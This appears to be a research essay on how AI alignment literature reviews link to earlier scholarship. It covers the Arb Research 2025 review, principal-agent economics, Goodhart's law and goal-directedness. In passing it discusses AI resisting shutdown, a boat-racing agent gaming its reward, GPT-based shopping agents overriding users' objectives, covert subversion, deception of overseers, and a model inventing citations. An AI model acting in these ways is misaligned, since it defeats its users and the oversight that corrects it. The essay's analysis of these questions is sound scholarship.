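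### What an entry contains

An entry in the 2025 review starts with a sentence or two on what the researchers are trying to do, followed by a "theory of change", an account of how success would make AI safer. Most entries also include some researchers' names, critiques, funders, an estimate of full-time staff and a list of the year's outputs.

Arb Research added two labels based on a scheme by Richard Ngo. The "general approach" is the kind of work, such as engineering or mathematics and philosophy. The "target case" is how hard the researchers expect alignment to be. In the optimistic case, for instance, a model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reaches its answers, while in the worst case, models seek power and hide it from the start.

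The entry on "behavior alignment theory" is typical. Researchers in this area use formal models to predict what powerful AI systems will do, such as whether they will resist being switched off. Arb Research labels the approach "maths / philosophy" and the target "worst-case", estimates that one to ten people work on it full time, and lists ten outputs.

None of the fields records where an idea came from. "See also" mostly lists related agendas and current projects. A few links to historical material appear in unexpected places, such as a "nice summary of historical problem statements" among the critiques of assistance games, in which an AI has to learn what a person wants while helping them.

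Organizing the surveys by research agenda also leaves out older work. According to Arb Research, an agenda can be held together by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", all of which describe people working now. A philosopher who answered a question in 1967 and then moved on would not be listed, because they have no current agenda, staff or funders.

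A survey can bring in older fields by classifying problems differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) covers the stages of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorts unsolved problems partly by whether they conflict with established risk management frameworks. A reviewer has to know what the older frameworks recommend to use that category, but can fill in every part of an entry in the shallow reviews without knowing the subject's history.

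### How Arb Research compiled the 2025 review

Arb Research collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. The team also added every Alignment Forum post, every LessWrong post tagged "AI", several other people's collections of links and a year's worth of Twitter, for a total of about 3,300 candidate links. A language model removed the irrelevant links and assigned the rest to agendas, but it made systematic omissions, so the team went through the remaining links again by hand. They asked ten friends to read the draft and fifty researchers to check the parts they knew best.

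The authors call the review shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. With around 70 agendas, that comes to 140 hours, or about ten minutes per link even if they did nothing but read. Larsen and Lifland had spent about three hours on each approach. Most of the increase from 300 links to 800 probably came from a wider search, since Arb Research estimates that the field grows by only about 20% a year.

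Encouragingly, Arb Research also searched for "steerability", which some academics use as a rival term to "alignment", and found papers that a search using only the alignment community's own terms would have missed. But this is only one extra term, and it finds only recent work.

To find critiques, the authors searched by hand and also looked for LessWrong posts that link to a piece and papers that Google Scholar lists as citing it. Like the database built with Claude, the link and citation searches find only work published after the piece.

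### What the theory entries cite

The theory section of the 2025 review is the best place to look for antecedents, because it covers agent foundations and related agendas. Its nine entries list 65 outputs. The table below counts the 54 whose titles appear in the copy on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. That copy gives no titles for one of the nine agendas, "High-Actuation Spaces". "Outside academics" are researchers based mainly in another field or in ordinary machine learning. Someone else might classify one or two of them differently.

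| Entry | Outputs counted | By outside academics | Subjects of the outside work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 9 | 1 | Whether an AI would let people switch it off |
| Tiling agents | 4 | 0 | |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 4 | 1 | Learning diverse human values |
| Heuristic explanations | 5 | 0 | |
| Behavior alignment theory | 10 | 0 | |
| Other corrigibility | 7 | 3 | Cryptography and hidden backdoors |
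| Natural abstractions | 10 | 4 | How minds and networks represent the world |
| The learning-theoretic agenda | 5 | 0 | |
| Total | 54 | 9 | |

About seven of the 54 first appeared before the review's year began, but only two before 2024. The two are a 2023 paper on representational alignment, which studies whether different minds represent the world in similar ways, and LessWrong's topic page on infra-Bayesianism. None of the 54 is from before 2020. The nine outside works are therefore new research by academics, not the earlier scholarship that critics of reinvention have in mind.

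The natural abstractions entry is the best of the eight. Its "see also" line refers readers from Wentworth's term to "representational alignment" and to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", a proposal that different AI models come to represent the world in the same way. A reader who knows only one of these names can find current work under the others.

Larks and Shah usually described the papers they chose. Arb Research give only the title of each output and usually its authors, without explaining how the works relate to one another, and readers can easily miss these connections in the works themselves. The agent foundations outputs include "Off-switching not guaranteed", by the philosopher Sven Neth. It concerns the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 to study when an AI would let a person switch it off.

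Suppose an AI is considering a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the AI instead lets the user decide, and the user knows whether the plan is good, she will allow it only when it is, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If *u* is the plan's unknown value, letting the user decide is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], which is never less than E[*u*] or 0, so the AI has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

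This is closely related to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an agent who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. In the off-switch game, the user's decision is the free evidence. Philosophers have since studied agents for whom the theorem fails, including some especially risk-averse agents that may prefer not to look. Neth argues that an AI might not value learning in the way the game assumes, and that even if it did, it might not be certain to learn what people actually want. Anyone designing an AI to accept being switched off would want to know this, but the entry gives only Neth's name and the title.

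Outside the theory section, Arb Research describe "mild optimisation" as getting an AI to "satisfice rather than maximise". Herbert Simon introduced "satisfice" in the 1950s to mean choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The four listed outputs are all recent, and three are by Roland Pihlakas, who argues that AI systems should keep quantities within a healthy range, as bodies do.

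Simon thought that people raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when good options are scarce. A very capable AI would find most targets easy to meet, so if its standards rose in the same way, it could end up behaving much like a maximizer. A designer following this agenda would have to decide what keeps the standard fixed.

### Whose questions organize the survey

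Arb Research also label many agendas with the "orthodox" alignment problems they could help solve. The thirteen problems come from a 2023 post by David Dalrymple (known as davidad), "A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them".

*Orthodox Problems*, a page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website, acknowledges that its list reflects one view of the field and gives the number of agendas for each problem. "Goals misgeneralize out of distribution" has 29, "Superintelligence can fool human supervisors" has 26, and "Value is fragile and hard to specify" has 24. These three account for 79 of the 128 labels. No agenda addresses the possibility that any plan good enough to prevent a catastrophe would be too complicated for people to check. Such counts require an index, and they help researchers find neglected topics.

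But the problems are stated in the community's own terms. One is that people "cannot be first-class parties to a superintelligent value handshake", roughly meaning that they may be too far behind a superintelligent AI to negotiate a compromise with it over goals. A political theorist might have a lot to contribute on bargaining between very unequal parties but would probably not recognize the problem.

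*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses more familiar headings. Its chapter on building trustworthy systems goes from "Specification & Validation" through design to "Verification", which are engineers' terms for deciding what a system is for and checking that it works as specified. "Value is fragile and hard to specify" is partly a specification problem, so a newcomer who started from the engineering term would find decades of work on how wrong requirements cause projects to fail.

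### Invented titles

Soon after the 2025 review came out, someone from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, found serious mistakes in the entry on its work. The entry listed three outputs with links to real work but titles that didn't exist, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment". The real titles were quite different, such as "Momentum Point-Perplexity Mechanics in Large Language Models". The entry also included a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which doesn't seem to exist and whose link was a placeholder with the word "example" in the address. The commenter thought a language model had made these up and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

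The entry now has the correct titles and no critiques. The authors don't seem to have answered this commenter directly. When another reader asked how much they had used AI, one of them replied that the review "was written entirely by us" and pointed to their account of how they used language models. In it, Arb Research say they gave the models one simple task at a time, such as extracting information about each link, and closely reviewed the results.

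Both statements could be true if people wrote the descriptions and a model supplied the titles. But these results can't have been reviewed closely enough, because opening the four links would have exposed every mistake.

Machine-assisted compiling widens coverage but makes such mistakes more likely, because people spend less time on each item. A small team can't read 3,300 pages carefully, so it lets a model do the first pass. An ordinary program that can't find a title on a web page usually leaves a blank or an obvious error, but a language model may make up a title that fits the subject, which a tired editor can easily overlook.

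The false titles did limited harm because their links worked, but the false critique could have convinced readers that someone had already published an objection to AE Studio's approach. Inventing an earlier paper would be worse, because a researcher might drop a good idea after a model credited it to a nonexistent paper from 1974. Old papers are often hard to find, so failing to find this one would be weak evidence that it was invented.

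Academic reviewers miss such errors too. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, had checked more than 4,000 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning. GPTZero found hundreds of invented citations in at least 53 of them, though three or more people had reviewed each paper. Some of the citations combined parts of several real papers under a believable title.

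The risk of false references depends a lot on the tool. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, argues that academic search tools built on language models have largely solved the problem by retrieving real records from a database before the model writes about them. Designers can reduce the risk further by letting the model choose only from a numbered list of retrieved papers and having an ordinary program print the reference. Small errors remain, such as a wrong year in the database. Tay warns that tools that search the open web can still pick up false references posted there.

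### Can AI find antecedents?

A tool that never invents a reference can still miss the right one, especially if the older author used different words. Many newer tools try to address this by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looking for texts with similar lists. In principle, this could match "mild optimisation" with a paper on satisficing even if the two shared almost no words.

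Evidence from mathematics is encouraging. In October 2025, mathematicians used OpenAI's GPT-5 to search for work on problems posed by Paul Erdős that a well-known website listed as open. The model found published solutions to ten of them that Thomas Bloom, the specialist who runs the website, had missed. An OpenAI executive mistakenly announced these as new solutions, and Bloom had to explain that "open" only meant that he hadn't known of a solution.

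In a less encouraging study reported the same year, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-written research proposals for similarities to existing work. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased earlier papers or borrowed heavily from them. The automated tools that Gupta and Pruthi tried were poor at catching these cases. Models have improved greatly since then, so the tools may do much better now.

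Both cases differ somewhat from agent foundations. An Erdős problem has an exact statement, so a mathematician can check whether an old theorem settles it, but forum authors often leave their terms loose, and deciding whether two vague ideas are the same takes judgement. Arb Research also tried using AI to group papers into agendas by content, and the results weren't very good, though grouping hundreds of papers is a different task from finding a precursor to one.

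Nobody seems to have published a direct test for alignment research. Such a test could pair forum posts with earlier work that anticipated them, give a model only the post, and check whether it finds the earlier work. The pairs would have to be ones nobody had discussed online, or the model might just repeat what a commenter said.

### The case for a shallow review

Arb Research wanted its review to help people look up what is happening, show new researchers their options and the standing criticisms, and direct them to specialists for "actual information". It also kept track of projects that hadn't worked out, and warned that leaving someone out is not strong evidence against that person's work. The review should be judged mainly on these aims, and readers seem to think it meets them. One called it an amazing resource for understanding the field's layout every year. Two instalments of a beginner's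 self-study journal link to it, so at least one newcomer used it as intended.

Tracing ideas would also have taken expertise that the authors say they lack. Someone who knows economics well might connect mild optimisation with Simon in a minute, while others could search for a day and find nothing. The authors had two hours for each entry, and it was sensible to spend them on current work, which goes out of date quickly and which nobody else was collecting on this scale.

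This defence is weaker for the series as a whole, because the 2023 review opened with a complaint that nobody kept track of what had been renamed. Adding a field for older names and sources would have taken little work, even if it stayed blank for many entries. The authors were already asking fifty specialists to check the 2025 review, and could have asked each of them to help fill in the field by saying who had worked on the same question before.

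## Reviews that start from an outside literature

Arb Research began with what alignment researchers were doing that year and had little time to look for precursors. A few authors instead begin with an established field or a single concept, and ask what earlier scholars worked out that could help with an alignment question. They find older work easily because they start from it, but they have difficulty deciding which of its conclusions still hold for AI.

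The economics of delegation has received the most thorough treatment of this kind.

### The principal-agent problem

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and knows things that the principal doesn't. Suppose a company's owner hires a manager for a project that earns $1,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It has an 80% chance of success if she works hard and a 40% chance if she doesn't. She dislikes the extra effort as much as losing $40. Neither of them minds risk, but the owner can't fine her if the project fails.

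If the owner can see how hard she works, he pays her $40 for working hard and nothing otherwise. He expects to keep 0.8 × $1,000 − $40 = $760. If he can see only whether the project succeeds, he has to offer a bonus for success. Hard work raises her chance of getting the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $100 to cover her effort (0.4 × $100 = $40). She then expects to receive 0.8 × $100 = $80, and he expects to keep $720. Economists call the $40 she receives beyond the cost of her effort an agency rent.

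The rent grows when success is weaker evidence of effort. If the project would succeed 60% of the time even without hard work, the bonus has to be $200, and her rent rises to $120.

In the original case, the owner could avoid paying the rent by selling her the project for $760. She would keep whatever it earned, so she would want to work hard, and he would do as well as if he could watch her. But she would need $760 up front and would have a 20% chance of losing it all. Economists and legal scholars have spent decades studying what to do when such simple solutions aren't available.

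### Incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this research to the reward functions that developers use to train AI systems. It is one of the two papers that the economics paragraph in the 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues is based on. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield works on law and economics.

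A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every situation. Real contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, because spelling everything out costs too much, or because a court couldn't check whether someone had met a condition. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. For example, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such mistakes are routine and largely unavoidable, so researchers should look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

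Some results from economics suggest specific designs for AI systems. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, strong rewards for those can do harm. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a developer can easily reward a self-driving car for a quick journey but not for being considerate to other drivers, so a weaker reward for speed might produce better driving.

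Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider the equivalent of selling the manager her project. A developer could reward a photo-labelling system for accurate labels and also for the success of the whole social network, including its advertising income and press coverage. They mention Google's software that labelled black people as gorillas, a mistake that probably hurt the company on all these measures. One drawback is that a capable system could also protect the network's press coverage by hiding its own mistakes.

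They then turn to the 1997 paper by Aghion and Tirole that Larks had found hard to follow. Its main point is that a well-informed boss can discourage an employee from finding things out. Suppose finding a good project costs an employee 30, and she gains 50 if her boss lets her pursue it. If he knows enough to overrule her half the time, she expects to gain only 25, so she doesn't look. If he stays ignorant, he will have to trust her, so she looks. For AI, this suggests that giving people the information they need for oversight could make a system less useful. Many safety researchers would accept that loss, but it helps to know about it.

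Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on Michael Spence, who showed in 1973 that employers can identify able applicants by paying more for a qualification that less able people find harder to get. Human correction moves a badly aligned AI further from its goals than it moves a well-aligned one, so an AI's willingness to ask for human input might indicate that it is well aligned. They acknowledge that a cunning system could ask often about matters where it already agrees with people and keep quiet about the rest.

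Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take their main proposal from legal scholars. Suppose a robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't mention vases. A human mover's contract may not mention vases either, but she walks around the vase. She knows her contract has implied terms, and that if she breaks the vase she may have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. A fixed rule against breaking vases would not be enough, since injured people might urgently need medical equipment in the boxes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI has to predict which actions a community would condemn in each situation, and count that condemnation against those actions.

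The paper offers a real mapping between the two fields. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) condensed it to six pages for a conference, and 29 of that version's 53 references date from before 2000, a far larger share than in the 2018 review. But they offer suggestions rather than new theorems or experiments. The comparison is also weakened by the fact that a contract gives an agent who already has preferences a reason to act differently, whereas training changes the agent itself. They acknowledge that an AI and its designer are supposed to share a goal, but argue that the two are in effect playing against each other as soon as the reward differs from what the designer wants. This argument assumes the AI pursues its reward, but a mesa-optimizer might learn to pursue something else.

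Some later authors returned to the scholarship on contracts. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) takes up the comparison and cites research on contracts as instruments of control and coordination, including several works that the conference paper does not cite. Progress since then has been slow, at least for language models. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still calls the implications of incomplete contracting for these models "underexplored".

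### What agency models can show about AI risk

The economist Robin Hanson used the same literature to argue against Paul Christiano's prediction of catastrophe. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems become extremely good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profits or a low number of complaints to the police, until pursuing those goals no longer gives people what they really want. In this future, systems that seek influence also spread, and people eventually lose control.

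In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replied that this doesn't fit what economists know about agency. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are as clever as anyone could be, and the resulting rents are still modest. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers, and thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing cleverer ones. He allowed that AI might be a special case but put the burden of argument on those who say it is.

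In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson tested this claim against the literature, with help from several economists and from Hanson and Christiano. They concluded that existing models provide little evidence for or against either scenario they considered.

Christiano told them that his scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems richer and more influential as a group, and the serious harm would come later, if they competed or fought with people. In the example above, an economist can calculate that the manager earns a rent of $40, but the model doesn't cover the harm to the owner if she later uses the money to buy a gun and shoots him.

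The study of how large the rents would be does transfer. The rents would tend to rise if AI systems did more complex work that people found harder to monitor, and to fall if developers could easily make copies that competed with one another. Carlier and Davidson thought economists could usefully model this, but found no existing work that did.

The other scenario is the sudden accident that Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared, in which a very capable AI pursues a badly specified goal in a way nobody foresaw. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification. It invents a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates. Nearly all agency models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they rule out this kind of accident.

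The microeconomist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that anyone could write down a model in which the principal overlooks a harmful action. The bad result would follow so directly that economists have had little reason to study it. The literature therefore doesn't show that such things can't happen.

Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, which is the situation people would face with a very capable AI. They found two after an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists. Hanson had said in an earlier discussion that such models exist and don't show huge rents. When someone asked for examples, he gave search results and links to three papers, none of which combined a less rational principal with a fully rational agent.

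Hanson objected to the review, saying that critics can accuse any theory of relying on doubtful assumptions, and that simple models, such as supply and demand, are useful even when their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions. He argued that if economists have neglected unawareness, someone who thinks it matters should build the models. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't defend his original argument. If a model assumes that the principal has thought of everything, its modest rents are not evidence about what happens when the principal hasn't.

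Other readers disagreed about contracts. Stuart Armstrong had argued that agency models assume someone can enforce a contract, which might be impossible against a powerful AI. Carlier and Davidson thought this was less of a problem, because people would quickly stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. One reader doubted this, since an AI might deceive people until it was too late, or be so profitable that people would keep using it anyway. Another thought of the "contract" as the motivation developers build into an AI, which wouldn't need a court to enforce it.

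The forum writer Wei Dai asked why agents who compete for a job should earn any rent at all. Carlier and Davidson softened a sentence in response and referred him to a textbook. The manager's case gives one answer. The owner should turn down a rival who offers to do the job for a $90 bonus, because hard work would gain the rival only 0.4 × $90 = $36 and cost her $40. Competition removes the rent if candidates can pay for the job in advance, which an AI with no assets of its own could not do. It can also reduce the rent if one candidate minds hard work less than the others.

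LessWrong's curators featured the review and praised its use of experts, but they wanted to know how Carlier and Davidson had searched the literature. Several of the review's conclusions depend on not having found any relevant papers, and without a description of the search, readers couldn't repeat it or notice what it had missed.

By early 2022, only five other forum posts and three comments had linked to the review. Three of the posts were an issue of Shah's newsletter, a report on grants and a summary of the debate over Christiano's scenario. The other two went further and worked on a principal-agent problem, the "greedy doctor problem", in which a patient needs honest advice from a doctor who knows more than she does and profits from treating her. The second of these discusses whether the problem could help with getting an AI to reveal what it knows.

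In a 2023 comment on Hanson's post, the researchers Phelps and Ranson reported that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode the objectives of the people they were shopping for in a simple online shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion", recent terms for AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, already have definitions in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people with private information. If that is right, alignment researchers were still relabelling ideas from this literature nearly eight years after Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had introduced them to it.

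### Goodhart's law

David Manheim, who commented on Carlier and Davidson's review, thought Goodhart's law was a better way to understand powerful agents and unforeseen consequences. He had written about the law with Scott Garrabrant. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

In a 2017 LessWrong post, Garrabrant proposed that this happens in at least four ways. Manheim then helped him turn the post into a paper (Garrabrant, *New paper*, MIRI, 2018). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides some of the four further and gives simple models of each. The examples in the table are Manheim and Garrabrant's, except the one about basketball players, which comes from the paper version of *Embedded Agency* (2019). The third column suggests a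 related idea from an older field.

| Variant | Example | Related older idea | Do they cite work on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A team picks basketball players by height alone | Regression to the mean | No, only a forum post |
| Extremal | A wind gauge reads too low in a gale | Extrapolation in statistics | No, though they mention "out of sample prediction" |
| Causal | A teacher raises pupils' grades, not their knowledge | Correlation without causation | No |
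| Adversarial | People breed cobras to claim a reward for dead ones | Incentives in contract theory | Not contract theory, but a social scientist and a book on the cobras |

In the regressional case, let G be what someone wants and M = G + error be what they can measure. If G and the error both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and the same spread, the best estimate of G is half of M. Someone who picks a candidate with a score of 4 should expect a true value of 2, because high scores come partly from lucky errors. Francis Galton described this regression to the mean in the 1880s. Manheim and Garrabrant instead say that it is "also known as" tails coming apart, a phrase from a 2014 forum post. A reader who searched for that phrase would miss the statistical literature that goes back to Galton.

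They use economics sparingly. Of their seven references, two are forum posts and two are by economists, Goodhart and Horst Siebert, who wrote the book about cobras. In a footnote they mention the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that patterns in past data can mislead policymakers because people change their behaviour when policy changes. They don't cite Lucas or explain how his argument relates to their categories, though they admit that the categories "do not match what was originally discussed" and promise a separate paper on the relationship. They also don't mention Holmström and Milgrom, whose example of teachers illustrates well how people respond to a measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made that connection a month later.

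A forum reader later complained that the regressional variant didn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. That seems right. Goodhart was concerned with patterns that fail because someone acts on them, but a tall basketball player can disappoint a coach even if height predicts skill as well as before.

Many other researchers adopted the four categories. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes them before turning to real cases, and *Embedded Agency* uses them to explain how optimization makes small errors in a goal worse. But few seem to have gone back to the economics literature on Goodhart's law. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes in one sentence that the law came from economics, then reviews only what AI researchers have written about it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites Goodhart's paper and the taxonomy,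 but most of its other citations are to AI research.

The most useful advance came from mathematics. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of choosing higher scores depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. With the bell curves above, a score of 10 still suggests a true value of 5, so choosing higher scores keeps helping. If enormous errors are common enough, a score of 10 is probably one of them, and pushing the score higher may be useless or even harmful.

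### Goal-directedness

Many arguments about AI risk assume that a very capable AI will pursue goals, but pursuing a goal is hard to define. Shah had pointed out in forum posts that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For a robot that only twitches, the function could give 1 to its exact sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else. In a 2021 literature review, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman extracted five tests for a good definition from earlier writing on the subject.

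They used forum posts by Shah, Richard Ngo, Wei Dai, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Flint, among others. The main philosopher they drew on is Daniel Dennett, who argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that people can explain a system by its physics, by its design, or by its beliefs and desires. The third kind of explanation is justified when it gives better or easier predictions, as it does for a chess player and even, in a small way, for a thermostat. They also used a paper on the nature of agency by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, and a survey of research in psychology and neuroscience by Ray Dolan and Peter Dayan. Psychologists have long distinguished goals from habits. A rat that presses a lever out of habit may keep pressing after experimenters spoil the food, while a rat that presses it to get the food stops.

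On Dennett's view, one can reply to Shah that the twitching robot's utility function is as complicated as the twitches themselves, so it predicts nothing that a plain description of them wouldn't. Ronny, a LessWrong commenter, had similarly proposed that a system has goals if maximizing utility is the simplest explanation of what it does. The reviewers pointed out the resemblance and said they couldn't tell whether Ronny knew Dennett's work. Surveys of forum research hardly ever address whether a writer knew the earlier work, though this is what distinguishes borrowing from reinvention.

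The five tests are that a definition should restrict what counts as a goal, and that a more goal-directed system should be easier to explain by its goals, adapt better to new situations, look further ahead and pursue its goals more efficiently. Shimi and colleagues found that only alignment researchers insisted that a goal-directed system must look ahead. To Dennett or a neuroscientist, a creature that thinks only about its next meal can still have goals. Alignment researchers probably care about foresight because an AI needs it to deceive people or gather resources for later. By comparing the literatures, the reviewers found an assumption that forum readers might otherwise have mistaken for part of the concept.

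They then applied the tests to four proposals. Dennett's does fairly well, but he never said how much better a prediction has to be. This matters because people readily see goals in things. In the 1960s, users became attached to ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist by turning their own words into questions.

Kosoy's definition is fully mathematical. Roughly, a strategy has goal-directed intelligence *g* if, for some goal, every program that does at least as well is at least *g* bits longer than a description of the goal and the agent's starting beliefs. Suppose this description takes 1,000 bits for chess, and every program that plays as well as a certain champion takes at least 10,000. The champion's score is then at least 9,000. The definition captures efficiency well but doesn't include looking ahead.

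Shimi and colleagues considered Kosoy's proposal and the utility-function version of Dennett's idea the most promising. They covered Flint's account of optimization but not Ernest Nagel's similar account of goal-directed systems.

A commenter disliked the review's method of collecting what people say about goals. The commenter would instead look for a definition that makes the arguments about AI risk work, and reject the arguments if there isn't one. Shah took a similar view when he summarized the review. Shimi replied that it would be hard to prove that no such definition exists, whereas if the arguments failed with a definition close to what most people mean, that would be strong evidence against them. Both approaches seem worthwhile, but only the reviewers' approach gives people a reason to read the philosophers.

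The review had some influence on the forums. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* adopts its five properties and examines how they relate to what happens inside a machine. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) developed a formal measure that works with either a known utility function or a class of possible ones. Their measure is similar in approach to one of the proposals the review favoured, though the review may not have influenced it. The definition is still disputed, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) draws on the biology of organisms to question whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively.

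### A checklist from cybernetics and safety engineering

Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, complained that safety researchers usually study one problem in one kind of AI system, such as how to interrupt a reinforcement learner. They wanted their survey to help researchers find neglected topics and to show developers which design choices affect safety. The first part lists features that safety researchers already worry about, such as whether a system can change its own code. The second part draws on early cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), machine learning and safety engineering.

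The second part works as a checklist. It divides systems by whether they have inputs and outputs, and identifies possible dangers even in those that seem safest. A program with no inputs could still give a wrong answer that someone relies on. One that can watch the world but not act on it might work out that it is confined and look for a way out. The checklist also covers what a system depends on. Engineers give critical equipment its own batteries or generators in case the power fails, and an AI that needs a live GPS signal is similarly vulnerable to losing that signal.

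Such a list can bring up questions that a researcher who thinks only about rewards would miss. But Hernández-Orallo and colleagues combine ideas from different fields without always saying where each came from. Their discussion of inputs and outputs, for instance, cites only work on AI. A reader could learn that a backup matters without learning what engineers have found out about designing one.

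### "Alignment Gaps"

The 2024 forum post "Alignment Gaps", by an employee of the telecommunications company Ericsson, discusses several fields. It argues that alignment papers often overlook relevant peer-reviewed research, which risks reinvention and denies earlier researchers credit. It acknowledges that some papers do better, and praises one on open problems in cooperative AI for covering related work well.

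The post pairs four alignment topics with academic ones. It suggests that interpretability researchers should look at formal verification, which means proving that a program behaves correctly for every possible input. It also suggests that research on cooperative AI might gain from work on fair algorithms. The other two pairings concern debate and human values.

In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges which has given the best information. The author points out that the original paper doesn't mention about two decades of research on formal argument, in which computer scientists had defined what moves a debater may make and when a claim should stand. In a standard example, the first claim is that a bridge is safe because an inspector passed it, the second is that someone bribed the inspector, and the third is that the witness to the bribe has admitted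 lying. The third defeats the second, so the first stands again. Researchers have rules for much larger sets of claims, but these rules usually assume that we already know which claims defeat which. A human judge might get that wrong when a persuasive AI is arguing.

On human values, the author recommends research on how to combine and reason with people's preferences. Developers commonly train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer and fitting a score to each answer. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than itself. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and economists have since studied many ways of dealing with them.

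The post contains neither of these examples. Its author says it will explain why the academic research is relevant to alignment problems, but not in detail how it would help to solve them. That makes the post more of a reading list than a mapping, and readers have to work out what follows from each pairing. It also leaves out agent foundations as "too broad and too vague to cover", though the risk of reinvention is probably greatest there.

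Readers' responses were friendly. One was glad to learn about the research on formal argument, but thought the post sometimes read like a complaint that a paper on human psychology fails to cite one on mice. The author answered that researchers needn't cite everything relevant, but should at least search briefly for closely related work using similar keywords. That advice is reasonable, but it works only if the older field uses similar words. Another reader wanted to write a comparable analysis of interpretability and the automatic writing of programs.

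The author reported that other researchers had recently formalized debate using the tools that the original paper had overlooked. They did this before "Alignment Gaps" came out.

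## Academic surveys of alignment since 2021

The forum post "Alignment Gaps" urged forum authors to read academic work. Meanwhile, academics have been writing long surveys of alignment for other academics and their students, many of whom never read LessWrong. These surveys could introduce forum ideas to university readers and explain which earlier work each idea resembles.

Mesa-optimization and corrigibility make good tests because both came from the forum community and then spread widely. Mesa-optimization occurs when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer. Evan Hubinger and colleagues named it in 2019 and published their work both as a paper and as a series of Alignment Forum posts. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Soares, Yudkowsky and two others named it in a 2015 workshop paper.

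### Three surveys

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is a survey meant to introduce beginners to the whole field. Ji, Qiu and their colleagues, most of whom worked at Peking University, have revised it several times. The 2024 version divides the field into "forward" and "backward" alignment. Forward alignment means training a system to do what people intend, by giving it feedback and preparing it for unfamiliar situations. Backward alignment means checking the trained system and governing how people use it. The results of these checks then guide the next round of training.

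The survey's introduction doesn't explain how its authors chose what to include, but they included a lot. The reference list is alphabetical and reaches number 359 by the name Kaplan.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) is mainly for machine learning researchers looking for a problem to work on. Its 42 authors, including Casper, describe 18 challenges in about 100 pages and pose more than 200 research questions, each roughly big enough for a dissertation. They discuss related work for every challenge but don't try to survey any area comprehensively, and they prioritized challenges that are "not speculative".

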